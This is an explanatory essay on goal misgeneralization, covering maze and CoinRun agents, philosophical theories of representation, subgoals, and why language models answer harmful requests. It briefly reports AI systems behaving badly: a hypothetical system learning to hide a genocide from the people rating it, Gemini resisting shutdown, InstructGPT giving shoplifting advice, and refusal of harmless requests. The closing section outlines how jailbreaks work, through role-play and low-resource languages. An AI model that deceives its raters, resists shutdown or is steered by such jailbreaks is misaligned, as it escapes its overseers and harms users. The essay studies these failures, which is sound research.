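Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible, and trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line. The agents differed only in the *random seed*, which sets the network's starting weights and the training mazes. Most of them strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the researchers made the line green, many of these agents preferred the line.

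The likely explanation is that the image stores colour as three grids of numbers, or *channels*, for red, green and blue, and yellow is bright in both the red and the green channel. An agent that had learned to find the yellow line using only the green channel could not tell it from a green line. It would also have trouble seeing a red line on a black background, because the line would not appear in the green channel. When the researchers offered the agents a red line and a green line on black backgrounds, the agents split about evenly, though many had no strong preference. These choices accounted for just over half of the variation in how often the agents chose the yellow gem over the red line.

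This counts against the idea that all the agents wanted yellow things, since agents that wanted yellow things should have gone to the yellow gem rather than the green line. The agents that preferred the green line seem to have been sensitive to shape whenever the line showed up in the channel they used, so they may have passed a red line because they failed to see it. However, channels do not explain every result. The researchers also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel was useful. A yellow line looks the same as a red one in that channel, so these agents should have preferred a yellow line to a red gem. Instead, they split about evenly between the two, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not say why.

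### Training history in place of evolution

A trained network has a history of selection, though not an evolutionary one. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) suggests that training is the counterpart of natural selection, so that the function of a pattern of weights is its role in reducing the training error. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that theories that rely only on evolution are hard to apply to artificial systems, and it recommends Nicholas Shea's looser version of the approach. Purely evolutionary theories are also hard to apply to people's thoughts about recent inventions. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) gives the example of iPads, which people care about although iPads had no role in human evolution.

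The three theories disagree about the maze agent much as they do about the frog. On Neander's approach, what the goal is about depends on which features the network responds to. For an agent that relies on the green channel, these might be brightness in that channel and perhaps shape. If brightness is enough, the agent made no error at the gem. By Dretske's 1986 standard, an agent that has stopped learning has a fixed list of cues, so it has no definite target to be wrong about.

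Millikan's approach is to ask what had to be true for the agent's behaviour to earn reward. The agent had to reach the goal object, because that is what the game rewards. In training, this object was always a yellow line. Calling it "the line" selects one of its features, and the images and rewards give no reason to choose shape over colour. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization *if* the designers meant the agent to collect lines and not gems.

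Suppose two teams train agents in identical mazes and get identical networks, but one team wants an agent that finds lines and the other wants one that finds yellow things. Both agents go to the yellow gem. If a network's function depends on what its designers were selecting for, the first agent has misidentified a line and the second has succeeded, even though their networks are identical. If the function depends only on the images and rewards, both agents have the same function, but it is too vague to determine whether either made a mistake.

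The first option suits tools. A fuel gauge's function is to show how much fuel is left because that is what its makers intended. But teleological theories are supposed to explain how anything comes to represent anything, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they cannot rest on functions that depend on someone's intentions. The first option could also rule out goal misgeneralization. If training gives an agent whatever goal its designers were selecting for, then the agent always has the intended goal and every failure is a capability failure. Langosco and colleagues' comparison with evolution suggests that training need not work this way, since evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people tend to care more about food and love.

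Relying on history raises another problem. Donald Davidson imagined a "Swampman", an exact physical copy of himself that comes into being by chance. According to teleological theories, Swampman has no beliefs or desires because nothing selected his brain states for anything. A network that acquired the maze agent's weights by accident would likewise have no goal, though it would go to the same gem. Defenders of these theories reply that this may be surprising but true, just as a liquid could look exactly like water and not be water. Even so, if we already know the network's weights, knowing its history doesn't help us predict what it will do.

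History may be more useful to researchers trying to interpret those weights. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue, considers a network whose activity pattern for horses sometimes also appears when the input shows a cow at night. A researcher who looks only for correlations would conclude that the pattern means "horse or cow at night". Asking what training optimized the pattern for could identify the response to the cow as a mistake. A commenter prefers to ask what the network predicts. If it confidently predicts that a flashlight would reveal a horse, it is wrong about the cow, whatever its history. This test suits systems that make such predictions, but the maze agent's policy only outputs moves.

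### The pointers problem

People also have goals about things they know only through cues. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth describes a person as an agent with a model of the world. Most of what the model contains, such as trees and other people's happiness, consists of *latent variables*, which the person infers rather than observes directly. The person's goals depend on these variables, not on the light that reaches their eyes. They also depend on the true state of things, so someone who wants their friends to be happy wants more than to believe that they are. The *pointers problem* is to work out what in the world, if anything, each of these variables corresponds to. "Tree" corresponds to a pattern that even an alien could find useful for making predictions, but someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts may care about something that does not exist.

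Wentworth imagines an AI system that learns what a person wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In some of the worlds, there is a genocide in a remote country. The person ranks a world low when the pictures include news photographs of mass graves, but usually the pictures don't show the killing, so the person doesn't notice it. The system may conclude that people prefer genocides to stay out of the news.

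In the maze, the reward depended on the goal object's actual location, so it was accurate, and only the network's way of finding the object was unreliable. In the ranking example, the reward itself follows a cue, because the system earns approval for worlds that look good in pictures. Under a theory based on training history, its goal would therefore be to produce good-looking pictures, and hiding a genocide would be a competent way to achieve that. On this view, a system has the intended goal only if the reward followed the intended target.

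Wentworth adds that a person's choices depend only on their estimates of the latent variables, so an observer cannot infer from the choices what the person would want if those estimates were wrong. This holds even for a perfectly rational person, whereas the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe comes from not knowing how an agent falls short of rationality.

Giving an agent a way to check a cue can help show what its goal is about. Unlike someone who only wants to see smiles, someone who wants a friend to be happy has a reason to find out whether the friend's smile is genuine. Experimenters could test a maze agent in a similar way by playing a tone during training whenever it was near the goal object. In the test, the tone would sound near the red line but not near the yellow gem. If the agent left the gem to look for the source of the tone, yellow was probably not its whole goal.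 But a sceptic could still say that its goal was "yellow or the tone", as with Dretske's bacteria and their second sense.

### Whether varied training fixes the target

Suppose the designers train a new agent in mazes where lines of every colour earn a reward and gems of every colour do not. Colour is now useless as a cue, so the agent will probably pass the original test. It may have learned to pursue lines, or it may pursue anything long and thin, including a crack in the wall. The designers can add cracks that earn nothing, but some other cue may still match the line in every training maze.

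Extra training can also strengthen the wrong cue. When Brown and Young trained agents on one object and then on another that shared a feature with it, the agents came to value the shared feature more and learned much less about the second object's new features. An agent that had learned to reach a red cross and then a red ring would tend to value redness more and learn little about rings. Reversing the training order could significantly change the agents' preferences. In these mazes, shape usually guided the agents more than colour did, so such networks do not generally prefer colour.

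Dretske's requirement suggests that a variety of cues would determine what the goal is about only if the agent never stopped learning new ones. Barry Loewer objected that every creature stops learning when it dies, so its list of cues is eventually complete. A network's list is also complete once its training ends, because it then stops learning new cues.

How much this matters depends on the target. For the designers' purposes, a line in a maze is anything that looks like a line, so a sufficiently narrow cue and the target are the same thing. Food is different because nutritional value is invisible, so a perfect imitation fly would still not feed a frog. Happiness is more like food. If everyone who smiles in the training examples is happy, adding more such examples will not teach a system to tell happiness from smiling. The designers need examples in which people smile but are unhappy, and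 a reward that reflects how those people feel. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an idealized version of their training method prevents goal misgeneralization. But to find the levels where an agent falls furthest short, the method needs a score that already follows the target when the cue is misleading.

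## Whether an agent can have the wrong goal if it cannot represent the right one

The maze agent that went to the yellow gem responded to some feature of its intended target. Another agent might be unable to tell its target from the background. If nothing in the CoinRun network responds to coins, it seems odd to blame the failure on what the agent values, because it could never have weighed a coin against the end of the level. Yet the agent still runs to the end skilfully and reliably.

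### Where the two definitions disagree

The two founding definitions of goal misgeneralization classify an agent that cannot represent the right goal differently. Langosco and colleagues would count its failure as a goal failure, but *Goal Misgeneralization* treats it as a capability failure because that paper's definition also requires the agent to be capable of the intended task.

Researchers may check only that the agent still behaves competently. Abdel Sadek and colleagues confirmed that their failing mice could still solve ordinary levels and competently pursued the proxy in levels where it led away from the intended goal. In the chests game, where the proxy is hard to define, they counted the keys each mouse carried. The test levels had at most three chests within reach, so a mouse with more than three keys was probably putting too much weight on keys. These checks rule out a general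 breakdown, but they don't show that a mouse trained on corners could have found cheese anywhere else.

### How quickly the agent would have to learn

Shah and colleagues provisionally count a model as capable of a task in a given setting if tuning it to do the task well there is quick compared with learning the task from scratch. Tuning might mean rewording a prompt or training the model further on a small amount of data.

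The simplest example from Shah and colleagues is an assistant that books flights. It learns from a woman's past choices by giving weights to three features: price, number of stops, and whether any flight is at night. She likes cheap daytime flights without stops. The assistant finds weights that fit her past choices but favour expensive night flights, so it books the worst trip on offer. Shah and colleagues count this as a goal failure, because anyone could correct the three weights. But they say the assistant is not capable of choosing the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no feature for that. In this example, being capable of a task means representing whatever the task depends on.

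A neural network has no such short list of weights, so the verdict depends on how much tuning counts as quick. Suppose an untrained network needs 200 million steps of play to learn to collect 90% of coins wherever they are. Two trained agents run past coins. Agent A has a coin detector but does not use it, and needs 1 million more steps to reach 90%. Agent B has no coin detector and needs 10 million more.

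| Tuning allowed | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of the original training (200,000 steps) | Capability failure | Capability failure |
| 1% (2 million steps) | Goal failure | Capability failure |
| 10% (20 million steps) | Goal failure | Goal failure |

Only the middle budget separates the agent with a detector from the one without, and nothing in the definition selects that budget.

The comparison with learning from scratch also makes the test too easy to pass. An untrained network in CoinRun mostly has to learn to jump and dodge, which Agent B can already do. Agent B therefore learns to collect coins 20 times faster, even though it starts out knowing nothing about them. A fairer comparison would be with an agent that learned the same skills in levels without coins. If the CoinRun agent learned to seek coins no faster than that agent, its training probably gave it no useful representation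 of them.

Langosco and colleagues got better results by varying the coin's position in training, but they did this with new agents rather than by training the failing agent further. Their result shows that a network of this design can learn to seek coins, but not that the failing agent could have learned to do so quickly. Shah and colleagues also trained new agents on their varied levels.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) come closer to a tuning test in *CoinRun*, a paper on a method owned by the company Aligned AI. Their agent trained with the coin at the end of the level, then explored 50 levels without reward, with the coin elsewhere. The method produced two guesses about the reward, roughly "get the coin" and "go right", and a person could choose between them by looking at a picture of each. After 100,000 more steps of training on the coin guess, the agent collected 71.7% of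 coins, compared with 59.1% for a standard agent.

Those extra steps are only 0.05% of the 200 million in the standard agent's training, which suggests that the missing ability was easy to add. But the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, so it is debatable whether it did the task well. Guessing the reward also required distinguishing levels by their coins, so the extra training may have created the capability that the test is supposed to detect, by teaching the agent what to look for.

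### Visible and invisible coins

Another approach is to test whether seeing the coin changes what the agent does. An agent that runs right will bump into some coins by accident, so the share it collects should be compared with the share it collects when the coins are invisible. If it collects half in both cases, seeing the coins does not help it, but a clearly higher share when they are visible would show that seeing them affects its moves.

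Langosco and colleagues included such a baseline, but their graph shows how often agents missed the coin and reached the end, not how often they collected it. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it less often than an agent that could not see it would have. Visible coins therefore seem to have attracted them to some extent, although the paper states that the agent generally ignores the coin completely. The size of that attraction is uncertain, because an agent that dies or gets stuck before the end does not count as having missed the coin. A lower rate of misses need not mean an equally large increase in coins collected.

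Shah and colleagues found no such attraction to the coin. They used a different training algorithm and a network with memory, and their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. They concluded that the agent reached coins only by chance on its way to the end.

Armstrong and colleagues compared their standard trained agent with a simple program that chose at random among moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right. The program collected 55.5% of coins, only 3.6 percentage points less than the trained agent. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's advantage may come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava. This comparison is less informative than testing the trained agent with invisible coins, because the program differs from the agent in skill as well as in what it can see.

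Any attraction to coins was too weak to make these agents seek them out. But even if coins had no effect on the agents' behavior, that would not show that the network doesn't represent them, because it might detect every coin without using the information.

### Looking for the coin inside the network

Trinh and Nguyen tested whether a CoinRun agent's internal state contained information about the coin. They trained two helpers to decide when the agent should hand over to an expert that could find coins in unusual places. One helper received the game image, and it called the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. The other received only the activations in the agent's second-to-last layer. It called the expert 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% without one, and it seemed to respond to ledges, where coins often lay. It performed nearly as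 well as if it had information about coins, but the activations apparently didn't provide that information.

This is good evidence that the coin was not easily available in the part of the network closest to the agent's moves, but weaker evidence that no earlier layer detected coins. The other helper could find the coin in the image, so the network must lose or ignore that information somewhere between the image and the move.

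*Understanding RL Vision* gives evidence that such a network can detect coins. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues studied an agent trained on the original version of CoinRun, with the coin at the end of each level. They found that a feature in the third of the network's five image-processing layers responded to coins. At one point, the network's estimate of its chance of completing the level jumped from 95% to 98% for one step, because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, which happened to be next to a wall, looked like a coin.

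That detail fits the missed-coin reading. When other researchers moved the coin in a slightly different version of the game, the same network ran past it. They could no longer find a feature that responded specifically to coins, although several responded to coins along with buzzsaws or coloured ground. The network may therefore have had a coin detector that worked well at the end of a level and poorly elsewhere.

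However, failing to find a clean feature does not show that none exists. Hilton and colleagues edited their network to blind it to buzzsaws, and the share of levels it lost to them rose from 0.37% to 12.76%. When they made the buzzsaws invisible to the unedited network, it lost 32.2% of levels to them. The edited network must still have been detecting some buzzsaws in a way the researchers had not found. They did not report a similar edit for coins, which could have shown whether the coin feature affected the agent's moves.

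### The mouse that tracked its cheese

A maze agent gives much clearer evidence of a representation. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to guide a mouse to cheese. In training, the cheese was at a random spot in a 5-by-5 region in the top right corner of the maze. The mouse had to find the cheese there, whereas the CoinRun agent could earn its reward just by running right. In test mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner.

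About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, or channels, which correspond roughly to maps of the maze. In 11 of them, the positive values followed the cheese. To find out whether the mouse's moves depended on these channels, Mini and colleagues replaced their values with values from another maze. They checked the mouse's most likely move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. That move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

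Raising just one of the 32,768 activations often drew the mouse towards the matching part of the maze, even with no cheese there, though this worked less well for places far from its usual route to the corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than any of these edits, so the network probably had other ways of tracking cheese too.

Mini and colleagues call this changing the mouse's goal. Another possible description is that the goal was still the cheese and the edit changed where the mouse represented the cheese as being. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) reports a similar effect. Researchers gave one patch of an agent's surroundings the same internal representation as its goal, and the agent often detoured into the patch even when it went on to reach the real goal. On either description, the agent's moves depended on a representation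 of its target.

The mouse's failures are therefore hard to explain by a missing concept of cheese. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71% of the time. It was more likely to go to cheese that was nearer in a straight line, even after Mini and colleagues controlled for walking distance. They conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze affects which one it pursues. For example, suppose the corner always has a pull of 3, the cheese has a pull of 10 divided by its distance, and the mouse follows the stronger pull. It would go to cheese 2 squares away, which has a pull of 5, but would go to the corner if the cheese were 5 squares away and had a pull of 2.

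An online post about the same network, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, leaves room for another explanation. It describes a channel near the end of the network whose high values make the mouse go up. When the cheese was in its usual region, high values almost always meant that the way to the cheese was up. When the cheese was elsewhere, high values still usually sent the mouse up, but this often led it to the corner instead of the cheese. Setting the channel to zero raised the mouse's success rate from 40% to 52% in mazes with the cheese at the bottom right.

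The post suggests that many such channels push the mouse in different directions and that the strongest total push wins, which fits the idea of competing goals. But the channel could also be part of a route-finder that gives wrong directions in unfamiliar mazes, which would be a capability failure. The improvement fits both explanations, because a mouse rarely needs to go up to reach the bottom right, so weakening any tendency to go up should help.

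Later work on a game with several targets found that an agent can also track which target comes next. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* studied an agent that had learned to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order before reaching a gem. A probe could identify the current target from one layer's activations with 99.3% accuracy. In a maze without locks, the agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding the same number to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key 94% of the time, and it still navigated well. If its designers had wanted the green key first, the problem would not have been an inability to find green keys. But the edit pushed the network outside its normal range, so it may not work the way the agent normally switches targets.

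### Lacking, unused and outweighed representations

These cases suggest that "the agent ignored the coin" can describe three conditions. The agent's network may not represent the coin, may have a representation that does not affect the agent's moves, or may have one that affects them less than something else does.

| Representation of the coin | Can a probe find the coin near the network's output? | Does the agent move differently if the coin is invisible? | What a repair has to do |
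|---|---|---|---|
| Lacking | No | No | Teach the agent to detect coins and to go to them |
| Unused | Yes | No | Make its moves depend on the coins it detects |
| Outweighed | Yes | Yes, at least in some levels | Strengthen the coin's influence or weaken its rival's |

Other factors probably outweighed the cheese's influence on the mouse, at least in many mazes. The CoinRun evidence is less consistent. Trinh and Nguyen's helpers suggest that a representation of the coin was missing near the output, while Langosco and colleagues' baseline suggests that coins had some weak influence. The agents came from separate training runs, so the same explanation may not apply to all of them.

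The idea of a wrong goal fits fairly well when an agent has the relevant representation but it is unused or outweighed, because the agent has the information it needs and does something else. The two definitions differ mainly over agents that lack the representation. Shah and colleagues make a good argument that an agent with no concept of coins cannot have failed to care about them, just as a person cannot be indifferent to a colleague they have never heard of.

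But a system can reliably pursue the wrong goal without any concept of the right one. Suppose a fan is meant to keep the air in a road tunnel safe to breathe, but its only sensor is a thermometer. Its makers adjusted it in summer, when heat and exhaust fumes rose together. On a cold day with heavy traffic, it keeps the tunnel at a steady 18 degrees while the fumes build up. It would be misleading to say that the fan disregards the fumes, because it cannot detect them. But it regulates temperature when its makers wanted safe air, which is enough to meet Langosco and colleagues' definition.

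The missed-coin reading also runs into trouble if the agent has no concept of coins, because it is hard to see how the agent could then want a coin and fail to recognize it. Someone could reply, following Millikan's account of the frog, that the agent's goal is about coins because coins earned it reward, even though it detects only the end of the level. Without a theory like this, the best description is that the agent both pursues the end of the level and is unable to find coins.

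Repairing the fan requires both adding a fume sensor and connecting it to the controls. Neither adding a sensor nor changing the controls would help alone. Calling the problem a capability failure draws attention to the missing sensor, but may make the fan seem merely ineffective when it is working steadily towards the wrong result. Calling it a goal failure makes that danger clear, but could lead an engineer to adjust the controls without adding a sensor.

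## Whether a wrong subgoal is a wrong goal or a planning error

An agent can represent its target correctly and still fail because it gets stuck on an intermediate step. An agent pursues a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* because it helps to achieve another goal. Someone who stops at a cash machine on the way to a market normally wants the cash only to spend it. If she is still withdrawing money after the market has closed, she may have come to want cash for its own sake, or she may not know that the market has closed.

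Agents use such steps, or *subgoals*, because long tasks are hard to plan in one piece. If an agent can move in four directions and its destination is 20 steps away, there are 4<sup>20</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion, possible sequences of moves. If it first picks three places to pass through, five steps apart, it searches only 4 × 4<sup>5</sup> = 4,096 sequences. Subgoals also make learning easier, because an agent reaches them more often than it finishes the task. Langosco and colleagues cite 2010 work by Satinder Singh and others, who noted that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when trained on a proxy for it. Valuing a step for its own sake may therefore begin as a useful shortcut.

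### Keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues tested this with a maze game in which an agent collects keys and uses one to open each chest. Only opening chests earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In the test mazes the ratio was reversed, so half the keys were useless. The trained agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it also spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already owned, which the game displays in the top right corner of the picture, instead of opening the remaining chests.

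Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who rebuilt the game, point out that a brief detour for a spare key can be worthwhile if it saves a longer trip later. Suppose a mouse in a corridor holds one key. Two chests stand 10 and 11 steps to its right, and another key lies 2 steps to its left. If each step of delay takes 1% off a reward's value, fetching the second key first is worth 1.73 chests, and opening one chest before coming back for the key is worth 1.61. If the mouse also fetches a third key, 2 steps further left, that has no chest to open, the total falls to 1.66, which is still better than fetching no extra key first. So a mouse that always hoards nearby keys may lose very little. Delay mattered even less for Langosco and colleagues' agent, because its training discounted rewards by only 0.1% per step.

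Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests, which makes this a goal failure. But the agent might still want to open chests and misjudge how many keys it needs. In training, the keys always ran out first, so it never had to compare the number of keys with the number of chests. Or it might follow a fixed order, collecting all the keys and then opening all the chests. That order could be part of what it wants, or it could be a plan for opening chests that worked well in the training mazes but no longer does.

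Further tests could help to separate these readings:

| Test maze | Keys are the final goal | Wants chests, misjudges the number of keys | All keys first, then all chests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chest, many loose keys, and the agent starts with ten keys | Collects the loose keys | Opens the chest, unless ten keys seem too few | Collects the loose keys, then opens the chest |
| Keys but no chests | Collects the keys | Has no reason to collect them | Collects the keys |
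| Chests remain, but no loose keys | Ignores the chests | Opens the chests | Opens the chests |

An agent whose goal was to *own* keys, not just pick them up, would avoid the chests in the last maze, because opening one uses up a key.

Chasing the displayed keys is a mistake even for an agent that values only keys, because it already has those keys and they lie outside the maze. Such an episode may therefore involve both a wrong goal and a failure of perception.

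### Shields after the monsters have gone

*Goal Misgeneralization* describes a similar agent in a small grid. It earned a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which earned nothing, but a collision with a shielded agent destroyed both the shield and the monster. The agent trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always around. In 200-step test episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters early, then kept collecting shields and missed apples it could have had.

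Shah and colleagues list the agent's goal as collecting apples and shields. However, it may have collected shields only for protection, because it predicted more monsters. It could observe that there were no monsters on the grid, but its short training episodes had given it little chance to learn that no more would appear.

The two explanations can imply exactly the same behaviour. Suppose a collision loses the agent one apple, and picking up a shield takes time in which it could have collected half an apple. An agent that cares only about its score should take the shield if it sees more than a 50% chance that the shield will prevent a collision. If it puts the chance at 60%, it will make the same choice as an agent that expects no monsters but values a shield at 0.6 of an apple. The actual agent collected fewer shields than an agent that always preferred them, but more than one trained on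 long episodes. This fits either a moderate liking for shields or a moderate expectation of monsters.

One could start the agent in grids with different numbers of monsters and count the shields it collects. If it collects many more shields when there are more monsters, it probably does so largely for protection. An agent with a memory should also pursue shields less during a long period without attacks, unless it values them for their own sake. Training on episodes of 100 steps removed the problem, but that should happen under either explanation.

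### The question about 6

The language model Gopher had instructions to give the answer once it had the values of all the variables, but when given 6 plus 2, it first responded with a question about what 6 was. It correctly handled sums with one or three unknowns, although its ten examples all had two. It could also do the addition, because it gave the answer 8 as soon as the user replied that 6 was 6. Shah and colleagues therefore had good grounds to say that it could do the intended task.

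Asking a question is normally a means of getting information. Gopher may have treated it as a required part of the task, or it may have mistaken the 6 for the name of an unknown. A user could test this by replying that 6 is 7. If Gopher then answered 9, it had probably treated 6 as an unknown, although it might just be deferring to the user. If it answered 8, it had not needed the information, and the question was a formality it had picked up from the examples. It might still have misunderstood what the user wanted, in which case a clearer instruction not to ask about numbers should stop the questions.

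### Where the task is cut

Many systems have a planner that chooses subgoals and a controller that carries them out. Suppose a nurse asks a hospital robot to take a blood sample to the laboratory. The planner sends the robot to the east lift, which does not stop at the laboratory's floor, and the controller drives it there without error.

| Part judged | Standard | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Whole robot | The nurse's request | Right goal, bad plan: a capability failure |
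| Controller | The nurse's request | Drives skilfully to the wrong place: a goal failure |
| Controller | The planner's instruction | No failure |

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two of these standards in one test. It studies agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings, and attributes each failure to perception, memory, planning or decision. It compares the planner's route with an expert's, but compares each movement with the agent's own plan, so a decision module that follows a bad route exactly gets a perfect score.

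When Chen and colleagues used their standards of correct output to repair failed cases, 81% to 97% of the repairs worked. This is good evidence that correcting the faults they found would have prevented the failures. It is weaker evidence about the planner's goals, because a planner that preferred a different room would score as badly as one that misjudged the way to the right room.

*Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) studies planners that propose impossible subgoals. In one of its games, the agent needs a sword and a shield to defeat a monster, and it can never put either down. When the agent already has the sword, a planner may still propose a route through a situation in which it doesn't. In one system, about 3% of the proposed targets were situations that could not exist in the game, and about 5% were situations that could exist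 but that the agent could not reach from where it was.

The researchers added an evaluator that estimates how many steps the agent needs to reach a target. It learns by setting the estimate for each situation to one more than the estimate for the next. The estimate is zero at the target and infinite if the episode ends elsewhere. It therefore keeps growing for a target that the agent can never reach, and the planner can reject that target. The evaluator needs training on impossible targets to learn this. In the main experiments, a quarter of its training examples used targets that the planner's generator had invented. Agents with the evaluator made fewer impossible plans and did better on unfamiliar tasks.

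The thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* credits this method with reducing both kinds of failure. That claim depends on the thesis's definitions, under which capability is competence at reaching targets and a goal failure is the choice of an invalid target. If we judge the agent as a whole, its goal was always to defeat the monster, and its only fault was a false belief about what it could reach. Both improvements are then improvements in capability.

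The evaluator would not fix the key collector, because useless keys are reachable and it would approve them all. An agent that picks unreachable targets needs a different fix from one that reaches useless ones, even though the thesis's scheme can count both as goal failures.

### Planning and execution in language-model agents

Language-model agents often write out a plan before they act, so researchers can replace the plan and see what changes. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) gave agents plans based on human experts' notes for tasks on live websites, such as finding a shop's opening hours. They concluded that the agents were limited mainly by how well they carried out the steps on the page, which suggests that bad subgoals were not their main problem.

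When GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote its own plans in ordinary English, 29.4% of its steps matched nothing in the human plan. Some were harmless precautions, such as a second search in case the first found nothing. The share fell to 15.4% when Aghzal and colleagues had the model write its plans in a formal planning language. Changing the notation presumably did not change the model's goal, which suggests that many of the extra steps came from how it planned.

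Errors can also arise between the planner and the controller. *Alpha* (2026) compares a language model with a scripted planner in 75 matched pairs of robot-manipulation episodes. Each succeeded in 33 of the 60 pairs that had physical faults or no fault. In the other 15, which tested corruption of the planner's output, the scripted planner always succeeded and the language model never did. A controller that receives a corrupted subgoal may pursue the wrong thing even though no planner chose it.

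*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) distinguishes between agents that depart from a sound plan and agents that faithfully carry out an unsuitable one. Sending each type of plan to a program built to execute it substantially reduced departures, but models still did not reliably choose the best type.

These studies tell us less about whether an agent had the wrong final goal. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes a group of classifications that divide agents' failures by component or by stage of the task. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (2025), for example, sorts 104 failures into planning, execution and response generation. In one case, an agent delayed its task by asking for unnecessary clarification, much as Gopher did. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) has a category for misunderstanding the user's goal but counts it as a planning error. If an agent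 understood the user's goal but pursued another, its failure would not fit easily into either scheme and would probably also be classified as a planning error.

### Whether the agent drops the subgoal

One possible rule is that a subgoal is instrumental if the agent drops it once it stops serving the final goal. This rule sensibly classes Gemini's resistance to shutdown as instrumental, because the resistance disappeared when staying on no longer helped with the task. It would also class collecting keys and shields as a final goal, because the agents kept collecting them when they were useless.

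That verdict is premature, because an agent that expects the monsters to return has not noticed that shields have stopped being useful, just as the woman at the cash machine may not know that the market has closed. The rule should apply only once the agent *recognizes* that the subgoal no longer helps, so applying it requires knowing what the agent believes.

The agent also needs a chance to change course. In the planners that Zhao and colleagues describe, an agent pursues a target until it arrives or a set number of steps has passed. If the limit is 20 steps and the target becomes pointless after 5, the agent may carry on for another 15, even though the planner chose the target only as a means to the final goal. The controller may have no information about that goal.

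Dropping a subgoal is not conclusive either. An agent that values keys for themselves might leave one behind because a monster is guarding it. The rule also works only if we already know the agent's final goal. If that goal is to collect every key and then open every chest, collecting spare keys always serves it.

The rule is still useful as an experiment. The experimenter first checks that the agent can detect the relevant change, then makes the subgoal useless and gives the agent time to replan. If the agent drops the subgoal and takes it up again when it becomes useful, the subgoal was probably instrumental. If the agent persists, it may value the subgoal for its own sake or may only be repeating a habit. To distinguish these, the experimenter can block the agent's usual route. If the agent finds a new way to a key it knows it cannot use, it is doing more than repeating a sequence of moves,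 and better planning would probably make it collect useless keys more efficiently.

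## Language models that miss harm and language models that disregard it

A chatbot trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes answers one anyway. It may not have detected that the request was harmful, which would be a capability failure, like overlooking a coin. Or it may have detected the harm without this affecting its answer, which looks more like a goal failure. The user could see the same answer in either case.

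### The InstructGPT example

An early case is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned on people's preferences to make it helpful, truthful and harmless. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT gave detailed advice. The original GPT-3 had only continued the text with more questions, such as how to get away with murder. Shah and colleagues speculate that the fine-tuning included few harmful questions. If so, the goal of giving informative answers to any question fitted the training as well as the intended goal of giving informative answers to harmless questions did.

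Shah and colleagues call this only a possible example of goal misgeneralization, because the people who rated answers during training were told to put helpfulness above harmlessness. If the raters preferred harmful answers, InstructGPT did what its training rewarded, and the reward was at fault. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters had disagreed with one another, which would have made the rewards for such answers noisy.

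Their doubt is about the reward, but it is also unclear whether InstructGPT could tell harmful questions from harmless ones. They list answering questions and grammar as its capabilities, and neither shows that it could. If it couldn't, the shoplifting advice is a capability failure by their own definition.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to do something its safety training should prevent. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why jailbreaks work. The first is *competing objectives*, where a model's capabilities and its safety goals conflict. For example, a user may tell the model to play a character who never refuses, so that following instructions conflicts with avoiding harm. The second is *mismatched generalization*, where safety training does not carry over to an area in which the model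 has capabilities. A model might learn to refuse harmful requests in English but still be able to answer them in a language that its safety training barely covered.

It is tempting to treat competing objectives as goal failures and mismatched generalization as capability failures. But each can occur whether or not the model registers the harm:

| | Model registers the harm | Model misses the harm |
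|---|---|---|
| Competing objectives | Staying in character outweighs the harm | The fictional setting makes the request look harmless |
| Mismatched generalization | It recognizes the harm in the other language but has learned to refuse only in English | It does not recognize the harm in the other language |

Wei and colleagues' categories describe how training left a gap. Deciding whether a model missed the harm or disregarded it requires evidence of what the model detected.

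### Separate directions for harmfulness and refusal

The main evidence comes from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025). A chat model's prompt usually ends with a few formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's message. When the researchers removed these tokens, models refused harmful requests much less often, which suggested that the refusal partly forms there. They therefore compared a model's activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt.

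At each point, Zhao and colleagues located one cluster of activations for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which cluster the model's mistakes fell closer to:

| Mistake | At the end of the request | At the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a harmful request | Closer to the harmful requests | Closer to the accepted requests |
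| Refuses a harmless request | Closer to the harmless requests | Closer to the refused requests |

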